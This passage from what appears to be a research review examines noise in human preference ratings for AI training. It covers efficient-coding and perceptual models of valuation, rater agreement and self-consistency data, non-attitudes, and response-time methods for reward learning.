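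On trials when the signal was more uncertain than usual, choices were less consistent and further from risk neutrality. The researchers express risk attitude as the winning probability at which a person's choices would be neutral, and 55% means no bias. The average distance from 55% was 18.5 percentage points on the more uncertain trials and 16.7 on the others. This difference is small, and the estimates of the amount were crude, correlating with the true amount at only about 0.17. Lapses of attention could also have caused both the uncertainty in the signal and the changes in choices, without the uncertainty affecting the choices.

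Another 58 people did a similar task with printed numerals. They were more averse to risk when the gamble came first, especially at high stakes. People whose choices were less consistent were also further from risk neutrality (r = 0.34), in line with what Khaw and colleagues had found. But only 10 of the 58 clearly had more noise on the first option, and 5 clearly had more on the second. Memory noise therefore explains the results less convincingly for numerals than for clouds of coins.

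### Foods that people rate twice

An experimenter can show a person the exact size of a sum of money, but can learn the value of a snack only from the person's reports, which are noisy. In this respect, the value of a snack is closer to the quality of a chatbot answer. Polania, Woodford and Ruff (2019) modelled this noise with efficient coding, the hypothesis that the brain devotes most of its limited capacity to the values it encounters most often.

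In this model, a value v passes through a function F that stretches the scale where values are common and compresses it where they are rare. The brain then adds noise of constant size σ. Back on the original scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about σ / p(v), where p(v) is how common the value is. If foods worth 7 are twice as common as foods worth 3, the person judges them twice as precisely.

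The model predicts that if a person rates the same food twice, the two ratings will differ. The difference should be smaller for common values, and also near the ends of the scale, because ratings cannot go past them. The noise that causes this difference should also make the person's choices between foods less consistent.

One experiment tested this by having 38 people rate 64 foods from Swiss supermarkets by how much they wanted to eat them. They then rated all the foods again, without advance notice, and chose between pairs of them. Each participant had to eat one of the foods they chose. In a second experiment, 37 people used a scale with 20 numbered steps instead of a plain line.

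Participants chose less consistently when their two ratings of the foods had varied more. The standardised effect on the log-odds of a consistent choice was −0.21 in the first experiment and −0.25 in the second, compared with +0.44 for the difference in rated value in the first experiment. Participants whose ratings varied more overall also chose less consistently.

The researchers then fitted the model to the ratings and used it to predict the choices, adjusting only the noise. It predicted the choices better than the alternatives they tried. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the choices alone, because the values and the prior came from the ratings. The model also explained the ratings better than one with equal noise along the whole scale. The fitted priors implied that people should discriminate better among foods they like, but across the two experiments the total value of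 a pair had no reliable effect on how consistently people chose.

Efficient coding also predicts that the average estimate moves away from the most common value, whereas simple shrinkage moves it towards that value. Precision falls with distance from the most common value, so an error of a given size in the brain's code corresponds to a larger error in value on the side further from the most common value. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel. Near the ends of a bounded rating scale, the model instead predicts a bias towards the middle.

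In a third experiment, 24 people saw each food once for 0.9 seconds and once for 2.6 seconds. With the shorter view, ratings near the most common value moved away from it and ratings further out moved towards it, compared with the longer view, as the model predicted. Giving people less time therefore changed their average ratings as well as making them less reliable. The result also means the shrinkage formula can get the direction of a rater's bias wrong, even if the rater relies on prior beliefs.

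### Confidence after a choice

If people knew when their sense of value was noisy, a researcher could ask them how sure they were. *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 33 people, who rated foods twice, chose between pairs while a camera tracked their eyes, and reported their confidence after each choice.

People again chose less consistently when their ratings of the foods were more variable (standardised effect −0.15), but this variability had no detectable effect on their confidence (0.01 ± 0.02). They were more confident when the two foods had a higher total value (0.28 ± 0.06), but their choices were no more consistent.

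Brus and colleagues then fitted an efficient-coding model that separated noise in encoding each value from noise in comparing the two. Confidence was strongly related to comparison noise (1.21 ± 0.22) but not to encoding noise (0.015 ± 0.068). People were also more confident when they gave more weight to the food they were not looking at (correlation 0.54, and 0.47 in a separate dataset of 28 people).

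The result resembles the noise blindness that Herce Castañón and colleagues found, but it may not apply to every kind of confidence report. In a fourth experiment by Polania and colleagues, 28 people said how confident they were in each rating, and people with more variable ratings were less confident (r = −0.59). People may judge the reliability of a single score better than the reliability of the values behind a choice.

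### How the range on offer changes β

The brain has limited capacity for representing values, so it can't devote more to some without devoting less to others. If it reallocates that capacity as the options change, how consistently a person chooses within one pair of options will depend on the other pairs they have seen.

Divisive normalisation is one way this could happen. Each neuron's response is divided by a term that grows with the activity of its neighbours. In a simple version of the circuit that Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, use, the response to option i settles at

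R_i = V_i / (1 + G),

where V_i is the option's value and G is the sum of the responses to all the options. With two options worth 4 and 2, G is 2 and the responses are 1.33 and 0.67. If a third option worth 24 is added, G rises to 5 and the first two responses fall to 0.67 and 0.33. The gap between them has halved. If the noise at later stages stays the same, this has the same effect on choices between those two options as halving β.

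Zimmermann and colleagues added a slower circuit that carries the effect from one trial to the next, and tested the prediction on two monkeys choosing between juices. Every block contained the same test choices, mixed with other trials with either a narrow or a wide range of juice amounts. Both monkeys' choice curves were steeper in the narrow blocks (p = 0.012 and p = 0.036). The amounts at which they were indifferent between the juices didn't change significantly, so the range affected how consistently they chose but not which juice they preferred.

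*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) studied the preferences more closely, also in monkeys. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, respond to the value of one juice, and their responses become less steep when its range widens. If the brain compared these responses directly, doubling the range of one juice would double the amount of it that a monkey wanted in exchange for the other. In 220 sessions, the amount hardly changed (a ratio of 1.006). The brain must therefore correct for the rescaling before it makes a choice.

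*Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (Schütt, Kim and Ma, 2024) reports similar adaptation in mice and macaques, whose dopamine neurons respond more steeply when rewards span a narrower range. However, *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex* (2019) found in simulations based on macaque neurons that choices were best at an intermediate range, so a wider range doesn't always make choices worse.

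In two preregistered experiments, Frydman and Jin changed the range of payoffs in gambles and found that people chose less precisely when the range was wide. A 2026 reanalysis of their data, in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, confirmed this but found that precision fell less than proportionally as the range widened, so doubling the range would reduce β by less than half.

Even a partial effect would lead a Boltzmann model with a single β to underestimate differences in value within a varied batch, because raters choose less consistently there.

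### The case for stable tastes

Many researchers explain the same kinds of behaviour with ordinary preferences plus noise. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned 33 people while they divided money between two equally likely outcomes. No participant's choices were fully consistent with a stable preference. The most inconsistent choices coincided with more activity in regions that also track value, but not with more activity in the visual cortex. Kurtz-David and colleagues explain this with a random utility model in which the noise arises as the brain computes value. This supports noise in valuation, but it doesn't rule out earlier noise in perceiving the amounts, because misperceiving an amount would also disturb the value computed from it.

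*The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, an experiment on time pressure, provides more direct evidence against the perceptual account. Fitted noise was about 40% higher when people had to decide quickly than when they had to wait (0.722 compared with 0.517). In the coin-flip example, 40% more perceptual noise would raise the prize the person needs from $23.78 to about $28. But the utility-curvature parameter was almost the same in both conditions, at 0.876 and 0.895. The perceptual account could still hold if time pressure mainly adds noise at the response stage, but this would need independent evidence.

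Similarly, if noisy perception causes risk aversion, people who make more errors should seem more averse to risk. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, found that cognitive ability affected errors but found no link between ability and risk preferences. It also warns that errors can be mistaken for risk attitudes. Suppose a risk-neutral person would choose the safe option in four out of ten questions. Someone who answers at random will choose it five times on average and look risk-averse. If a risk-neutral person would instead choose it six times, the person answering at random would look risk-seeking. Khaw's and de Hollander's teams reduced this problem by estimating people's consistency separately from their indifference points.

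Khaw and colleagues also discuss a result that their model has trouble explaining, from a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Multiplying the amounts in hypothetical gambles by as much as 90 barely changed people's choices, but people became more averse to risk when larger amounts of real money were at stake. If people perceive a number the same way whether or not the money is real, perception can't explain the difference. Khaw and colleagues accept that ordinary diminishing utility may matter for large sums.

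Some of the apparent noise in repeated choices may also come from real changes in preference rather than misperception. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalysed the choices of 30 people who saw the same snacks many times, and found that how much they valued the snacks shifted during the session.

Perceptual noise therefore probably contributes to apparent preferences, but these experiments don't show that it accounts for most of them. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that manipulated how clearly people perceived the options, and several of those come from overlapping research groups in Zurich.

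### What might carry over to text

Nobody in these experiments compared two pieces of writing, so applying the results to raters is an inference. The coin-flip mechanism seems the most likely to apply to them, because it only requires that a person perceive one part of an option less clearly than another.

Suppose a rater cares equally about a unit of correctness and a unit of formatting. Formatting is visible at a glance, but correctness is hard to judge, so the rater shrinks their impression of it with a weight of 0.5. Answer A is better than answer B by 1.5 units in correctness and worse by 1 unit in formatting. A is better overall by 0.5, but the rater perceives its advantage in correctness as only 0.75 on average. If the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, the rater chooses A only 36% of the time. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn that raters care half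 as much about correctness as about formatting.

If raters adapt to the answers they have recently seen, the effect of range would carry over to them. They would notice smaller differences in quality in a batch of answers from one strong chatbot than in a batch that mixes strong and weak ones. This is less certain, because raters have minutes to read an answer and can apply written guidelines, while the monkeys chose between drops of juice.

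The way a question is asked could also change what a person seems to prefer. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) predicts that people's attitude to risk depends more on the stakes when they state a dollar value for a gamble than when they choose between two options. By analogy, scores and comparisons from the same rater could imply different reward functions even if the rater's values stayed the same.

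A developer could test the correctness example by giving some raters a reliable fact-check of each answer. If raters care less about correctness, the check should make their choices more consistent without changing how they trade correctness against formatting. If they were instead shrinking a noisy impression of correctness toward what they expected, the check should lead them to give correctness more weight.

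## What does the noise in real AI training ratings look like?

Raters of AI outputs often disagree with one another, and they often reverse their own choice when they see the same pair of answers again. Some of this disagreement looks like the independent error that the Boltzmann formula assumes, but some depends on what the answers contain. Some ratings may not reflect any stable preference, in which case no model of noise can recover one.

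### How often raters agree with each other

Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites agreement of 63% in an older dataset of helpful and harmless replies, and 73–77% for text summaries. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, calculated from all the individual ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons, but only after keeping the three ratings of each pair that agreed most, out of up to five, and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. This kind of filter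 can produce agreement even from random ratings, because if five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three of them always agree.

Broukhim and colleagues had about nine people read and rate each of 200 chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The reliability of a single rating was 0.24, meaning that only about a quarter of the variance in ratings came from differences between the answers. If raters' errors are independent, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

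k · R / (1 + (k − 1) · R),

where R is the reliability of one rating. This gives 0.56 for four raters, the number MultiPref used, and 0.74 for nine. A reliability of 0.9 would take about 28.

With enough raters, averages become very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between them. A bias that all the raters shared would be just as stable, because it would appear in both halves.

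### How often raters agree with themselves

Disagreement between raters could come from noise or from different tastes. Asking the same person the same question more than once helps separate the two, but few preference datasets include repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge 75 pairs of AI answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, the same rate as in the earlier example of someone who makes independent errors on 20% of choices. Fewer than the remaining 32% were reversals, because someone who first preferred A and later called the answers "about the same" also counted as inconsistent.

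People were more consistent when they saw a larger difference, as the Boltzmann formula predicts. They repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. With so few repeats, though, that gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Lapses of attention are unlikely to explain most of the inconsistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater as either judging a pair carefully or picking at random. Under that model, if careful judgments were perfectly stable, raters would have to pick at random on 40% of pairs to produce 68% agreement. Raters seem more attentive than that on easy items. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were, and gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 cases. When they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they repeated their exact score for overall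 similarity in only 16 of 24 cases.

Two raters with the same preferences and the same rate of independent error would agree with each other as often as each agrees with their own earlier ratings. If 68% self-agreement is typical, noise within each rater could account for much of the disagreement between raters. But the figures for self-agreement and for agreement between raters come from different datasets, and we would need both from the same one for a firm answer.

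The largest recent study of repeated choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 choices, with six choices repeated twice in every session. Depending on the choice, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time.

People were less consistent when the two patients were closer in value, according to a Bradley-Terry model of their other choices. This again fits the Boltzmann formula. But at a given level of difficulty, people who weighed more features of the patients were also less consistent. A single β for everyone would not capture this. We would expect it if noise entered each time a person added a piece of evidence, as Drugowitsch and colleagues found with striped patterns.

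Some people also changed how they decided. One group relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most, while another substantially changed the weights they gave to different features from session to session. Reward models had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the type of model, when they were trained on the choices of people whose answers and weights were both unstable. Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from choices alone whether someone who simplifies how they decide is getting tired or working out what they believe. Developers would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness but learn from those that come from people working out their beliefs.

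### Disagreement that depends on the answers

Under the Boltzmann formula, an even split between raters means that two answers are equally good, so we would expect most raters to have only a slight preference. But Zhang and colleagues found raters who strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. This looks more like a difference in taste than random error in comparing two equally good answers.

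"Diverging Preferences" examined samples of pairs on which raters disagreed and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and factual errors and similar faults were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. Bradley-Terry reward models trained on these data were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

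*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. Answer length can produce both a bias that annotators share and a difference in their tastes. Longer answers received higher ratings on average in Broukhim and colleagues' data, but Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about how much detail they want.

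A Bayesian rater who expected long answers to be better would also favour them, and more strongly when quality was hard to judge. But long answers may in fact be better, and neither study varied how hard the answers were to check. The length effect is therefore consistent with shrinkage but is not good evidence for it.

The order of the answers matters in some formats. Broukhim and colleagues showed answers one after the other, and people rated the second about 2.6 points higher. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the average preference for one position over the other was almost exactly zero. Showing the two answers in random order cancels a constant bonus for one position. It would not cancel the effect that de Hollander and colleagues found with money, where people pulled the amount they had to remember towards the average. If raters did the same with the first answer, coming first would hurt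 good answers and help bad ones, and measuring only the average order effect would miss this.

Broukhim and colleagues also had a second group listen to the same answers. The same answer had the higher average rating in both groups for only 53 of 100 prompts. Some of this disagreement is noise that remains after averaging nine raters, but the effect of listening also varied across prompts by more than chance would explain. Giving each format its own β would not capture such changes in which answer is preferred.

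Companies that supply raters may influence how strongly those raters state their preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters managed by Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those managed by Translated more often gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to be decisive, though the prompts given to Translated's raters may also have been easier. If training is the cause, treating strong ratings as large differences in quality will confuse a rating habit with a preference.

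### Fatigue, time pressure and the rater's state

Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over 20 trials, even though people sped up. Paid raters often work much longer. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students' agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

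The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, which could be a sign of serial dependence. However, someone who labelled every tweet independently, in the proportions of the finished dataset, would average runs of about 1.6, so a change in the mix of tweets could explain much of the increase.

Agreement had no clear relationship with how fast the students worked, but it was higher when they labelled a tweet at about the same time. It was 0.98 when all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the longer gaps to exams and deadlines. The near-perfect agreement within a minute might mean that the students were talking to each other, which would make the early batches look better than they were.

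Time pressure can make judgments less accurate. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people judged relevance and trustworthiness better when they had enough time. A lower β could represent this loss of accuracy, but not a change in the criterion people use. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes such a change in an earlier experiment, in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on the wording of the rule than those who had to answer within four seconds. If raters behave similarly, hurrying them changes which answer they prefer as well as how reliably they choose it.

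*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, released in July 2026 and revised in September, proposes a way to look for "rater state shifts", which are sustained changes in a rater's attention, emotions or self-control caused by working conditions. In its model, a rater in state s chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with a state-dependent reward r(A | s), and the training data reflect the average of these choice probabilities over all states.

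Suppose a blunt answer is worth 1 unit more than a comforting one to a calm rater, and 1 unit less to a distressed one. If raters are distressed 30% of the time, they choose the blunt answer in 59% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit estimates its advantage at 0.37 units. Adding raters won't change this estimate, even if their moods are independent, as long as distress is equally common among them.

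The mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet shown that raters' preferences shift in this way. The paper offers five predictions, an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. It acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who rank chatbot answers. It suggests that workers may carry strain from one job to the other.

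### Ratings with no preference behind them

All these explanations assume that the rater has a preference, even if it is noisy or changes with the situation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the person answers without having an opinion.

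Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people wrote to chatbots and rated the replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

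These rates alone don't show that raters lack preferences. The researchers set the threshold at 15 points because that was about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores, and Gaussian noise exceeds one standard deviation 32% of the time. Also, 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had different prompts or replies, so the rater may have had a reason to score them differently.

The 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to identical replies from the same chatbot are more informative. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories.

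| Category | What lies behind the rating | Example, with one person's scores | Share of cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% | Ask the question better |
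| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% | Train on it |

Since all 44 cases were inconsistent, the shares don't show how common each category is among ratings in general. The labels also depend on the researchers' opinion of what a person could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes because they saw no reason to rate such replies differently. But there may have been a reason, since a polite greeting could deserve a high score beside worse replies and a middling score beside better ones.

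Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms made essentially the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request phrased differently. On average, raters scored the first version 15 points higher, so part of the difference was a shared reaction to the wording, which averaging across raters would not remove.

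### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then simulated five-person panels, labeling a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

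Both figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The paper's appendix counts 17 prompts that flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 that flip when only the inconsistent half does. The figure of nearly 19% combines both groups, which make up 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts. Removing the inconsistent raters seems to flip only the first 17, or about 11%. Some close votes would also flip if a random half of the raters left. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

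The measure of inconsistency may also include real differences in severity between prompts. For each person, the researchers took the variance of the scores for different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance of random groups of that person's scores. Suppose one rater gives 100 to all four prompts on a theme, and another gives 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the prompts differ in severity. The second rater has a lower average, at 70, and counts as less consistent even if they would repeat every score exactly. The finding that inconsistent raters judge prompts to be less harmful (a correlation of −0.65) may therefore arise partly because some raters make finer distinctions.

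Raters' age, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't use them to screen raters in advance. Differences between topics accounted for about half of the variance these characteristics left unexplained, and differences between people accounted for only 11%. This resembles item-dependent noise, which a single β per rater can't represent.

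A random utility model can accommodate some non-attitudes. If a rater doesn't care which of two greetings is better, both have the same value and the choice is a coin flip, which averages out over many comparisons. But if raters without a preference follow a cue such as length or order, a reward model will learn the cue. Constructed preferences are closer to the sampling account of Sanborn and colleagues, in which a person draws one consideration at a time. But if the wording of a question changes which considerations come to mind, averaging repeated answers gives a preference specific to that wording. A layered noise model would still estimate a "true" value, with no sign that a differently worded question would have produced another.

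Developers can look for such cases cheaply by showing raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would not reveal that a rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative".

### An error relative to what?

Whether that rater is making an error depends on why the developer asked for the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, they apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds acceptable. Under the authority model, they are a representative group with a right to help decide how the system behaves.

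Suppose 60% of raters find a joke acceptable and 40% find it offensive. If the raters are extending the developer's standards, one group is wrong, and the developer can say which. If they are evidence of what the community thinks, the 60–40 split is the finding, and treating the minority as noise would discard part of it. If they have the authority to decide, the majority may win the vote, but the minority made no mistake.

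Coyne therefore argues that agreement scores are a sensible check on quality when raters apply the developer's standards or judge facts, but not when they represent a population. Likewise, a low β fitted to a pool of raters may reflect careless fact-checking in one project and a diverse public in another.

This choice also affects layered models, because each layer needs a standard for what counts as noise. Misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button is an error under all three models, because the rater would want to correct it. Disagreement about how much warmth is worth is an error only if the developer has already decided the answer. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing a model for each. For example, a developer could treat raters as evidence on whether a medicine's dose is correct and as representatives on how blunt the advice should be.

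## What parts of these noise models have already been built into preference learning?

No published system seems to infer rewards for AI training with a full predictive-processing model of the rater, but researchers have borrowed single parts of such models. Several methods use the time a rater takes to choose, one lowers β when a choice looks biased, and one project simulated the neurons behind film ratings.

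The closest work in active inference learns preferences from demonstrations. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) argues that expected free energy can serve as a negative value function in reinforcement learning, and proposes a way to learn the preference distribution from an expert's behaviour. This addresses the gap in research on preference distributions that Torresan and colleagues pointed out. But the method does not model how a rater reads two answers and misjudges one of them.

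### Film ratings from simulated neurons

Kevin Jasberg and Sergej Sizov built the most literal Bayesian-brain model of a rater. In their experiment, 67 people watched trailers online and rated five of them on a five-star scale, five times each, with other trailers in between as distractors. *Neuroscientific User Models* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2018) reports that people gave a trailer the same rating all five times in only 35% of cases, two different ratings in 50%, and three or more in 15%. A two-page paper with the same title describes the 65% with changed ratings as a share of participants, but the longer paper counts ratings, which makes more sense because a person can be consistent about one trailer and not another. Someone who gives their usual rating 81% of the time, with independent errors, would give the same rating all five times in about 35% of cases.

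The model explains this variation with a population of neurons, each of which prefers a particular rating. If the person's underlying judgment is s, a neuron that prefers rating p fires at an average rate of

f(s) = g · h(s − p) + o,

where h is a bell curve of width w, g is the gain and o is a background rate. The actual number of spikes varies randomly around this average (a Poisson distribution), so the same judgment produces a different pattern of activity each time. A decoder then turns the pattern into a rating. Jasberg and Sizov compared four decoders. One takes the preferred rating of the most active neuron, and another averages all the preferred ratings, weighted by activity. The third picks the rating that makes the activity most likely, and the fourth, which is the Bayesian one, combines that likelihood with a prior.

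They searched billions of parameter settings for those that best reproduced each person's ratings of each trailer. The search took six days on 400 processors. The Bayesian decoder fitted best, but this is weak evidence, because the model has five adjustable parameters and a choice of decoder to explain each set of five ratings. About five settings fitted equally well when a person's ratings of a trailer varied, and about 300 when they didn't.

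Jasberg and Sizov then tested whether the neural parameters could improve recommendations. They grouped similar people and used each group's average to predict ratings of the fifth trailer. Grouping people by all the parameters, or by the gain alone, gave better predictions than grouping them by their repeated ratings. Grouping by the width w or the background rate o gave worse predictions than both baselines. The results overlapped a good deal between runs. Most of the methods also formed the groups before deleting the ratings they had to predict, which made the test easier than real recommendation. The test didn't show whether the model recovers what people value, since nobody knew their true opinions of the trailers.

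The experiment also shows a problem with repeated ratings. In *Bayesian Brain meets Bayesian Recommender* (2017), the same researchers found that rating behaviour in the first and fifth rounds differed significantly from that in the middle three. They think participants noticed the repetition after the second round and began to remember their answers, until there were too many trailers to remember. If so, a developer who shows raters the same item twice in quick succession will partly measure their memory.

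### One model for choices and times

The other methods need no simulated neurons. Most of them use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The evidence starts at zero, and after time t it stands at

E(t) = v · t + B(t),

where v is the reward gap between answers A and B, and B(t) is random noise (Brownian motion) with variance t. The rater chooses A if the evidence reaches +1/2 first, and B if it reaches −1/2 first.

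The probability P of choosing A follows from the fact that exp(−2v · E) has an average of 1 at every moment. The drift multiplies it by exp(−2v² · t), and the noise raises its average by exactly the inverse factor. The average is still 1 when the rater chooses, and at that point the quantity equals exp(−v) if they chose A and exp(v) if they chose B. Therefore

P · exp(−v) + (1 − P) · exp(v) = 1, which gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)).

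This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

For the mean time, note that the evidence grows by v per unit of time on average, so at the moment of choice it averages v times the mean time. It also averages P/2 − (1 − P)/2, which equals tanh(v/2)/2, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. So

mean time = tanh(v/2) / (2v),

or 1/4 when the answers are equally good.

| Reward gap v | Choices of the better answer | Mean time |
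|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.151 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 |
| 12 | more than 99.99% | 0.042 |

When the gap between two answers is large, choices stop being informative about its size, but response times keep falling as it grows. If 100 raters compare two answers with a gap of 6, there is a 78% chance that all of them choose the better one. If they do, a Bradley-Terry fit to that pair alone would estimate an infinite gap. Their average response time would have a standard error of only about 6%.

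In this model, β also measures the rater's caution. If the thresholds are at ±a instead of ±1/2, then β = 2a and the mean time is a · tanh(a · v)/v. A more cautious rater collects more evidence before choosing, and so is slower and more consistent. Response times therefore help separate the two possible explanations of 95% agreement. Careful raters with a = 1 and a gap of 1.5 would take 0.60 on average, while careless raters with a = 1/2 and a gap of 3 would take 0.15. This comparison has to assume that evidence is equally noisy for both groups, because multiplying the gap, the threshold and the noise by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times.

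### Turning times into rewards

If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals v/a. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this ratio to find a person's favourite option within a limited time. They assume an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. Their method calculates the ratio for each pair the person has judged, then estimates the weights by ordinary linear regression. The usual method uses only choices and estimates the weights by logistic regression.

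The theory shows why response times help most when preferences are strong. The information in a single choice is proportional to its variance, which falls 18-fold as the preference gap grows from 3 to 6. The guarantee for the combined method depends instead on the shortest mean response time among the questions, and mean response time falls by less than half over the same range.

Li and colleagues tested the method with three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, then simulated the participant's answers from the fitted model. Using response times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong favourite. It also beat a strategy of asking mainly about close calls, where each choice is most informative. Close calls take people longest, and the system doesn't know in advance which questions will be close. But the simulated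 people obeyed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these tests don't show how well the method works for people who don't.

Rater data presents another difficulty, because most pairs of answers get only a few ratings and so have no reliable average time. A developer can train a second model to predict the mean time for each pair, but any error in that prediction carries over into the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss function that reduces this problem. With thresholds at ±1, it is the average of

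(Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)².

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t is the predicted mean time, r₀ is a rough estimate of the reward gap based on choices alone, and r is the final estimate. For a single pair with unlimited data, the error in r works out as

(true gap − r₀) · (true mean time − t) / t.

The errors in r₀ and t multiply, so r is correct if either r₀ or t is. If the predicted time is 10% too high and the rough reward is 20% too low, dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives a reward 9% too low, but the new loss gives one only 1.8% too low.

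Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in the features, the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of the method that also uses response times grows only polynomially. They also tested the response-time loss on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons between generated images, and it produced much more accurate rewards than the standard loss. The images and prompts were real, but an existing reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times.

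### When the clock also measures reading

A rater's recorded time includes the time spent reading the answers and clicking a button, which psychologists call non-decision time. Li and colleagues found that leaving it in hardly affected their results, but they had assumed it was the same for every question a person answered. That assumption may be reasonable for pictures of snacks, but chatbot answers vary greatly in length, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text.

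Suppose the gap between two answers is 3, so deciding takes 0.151 on average, and reading adds 0.1 because the answers are long. A developer who counts reading time as decision time will estimate a gap of only 1.8. Differences between long answers will therefore seem smaller than equal differences between short ones.

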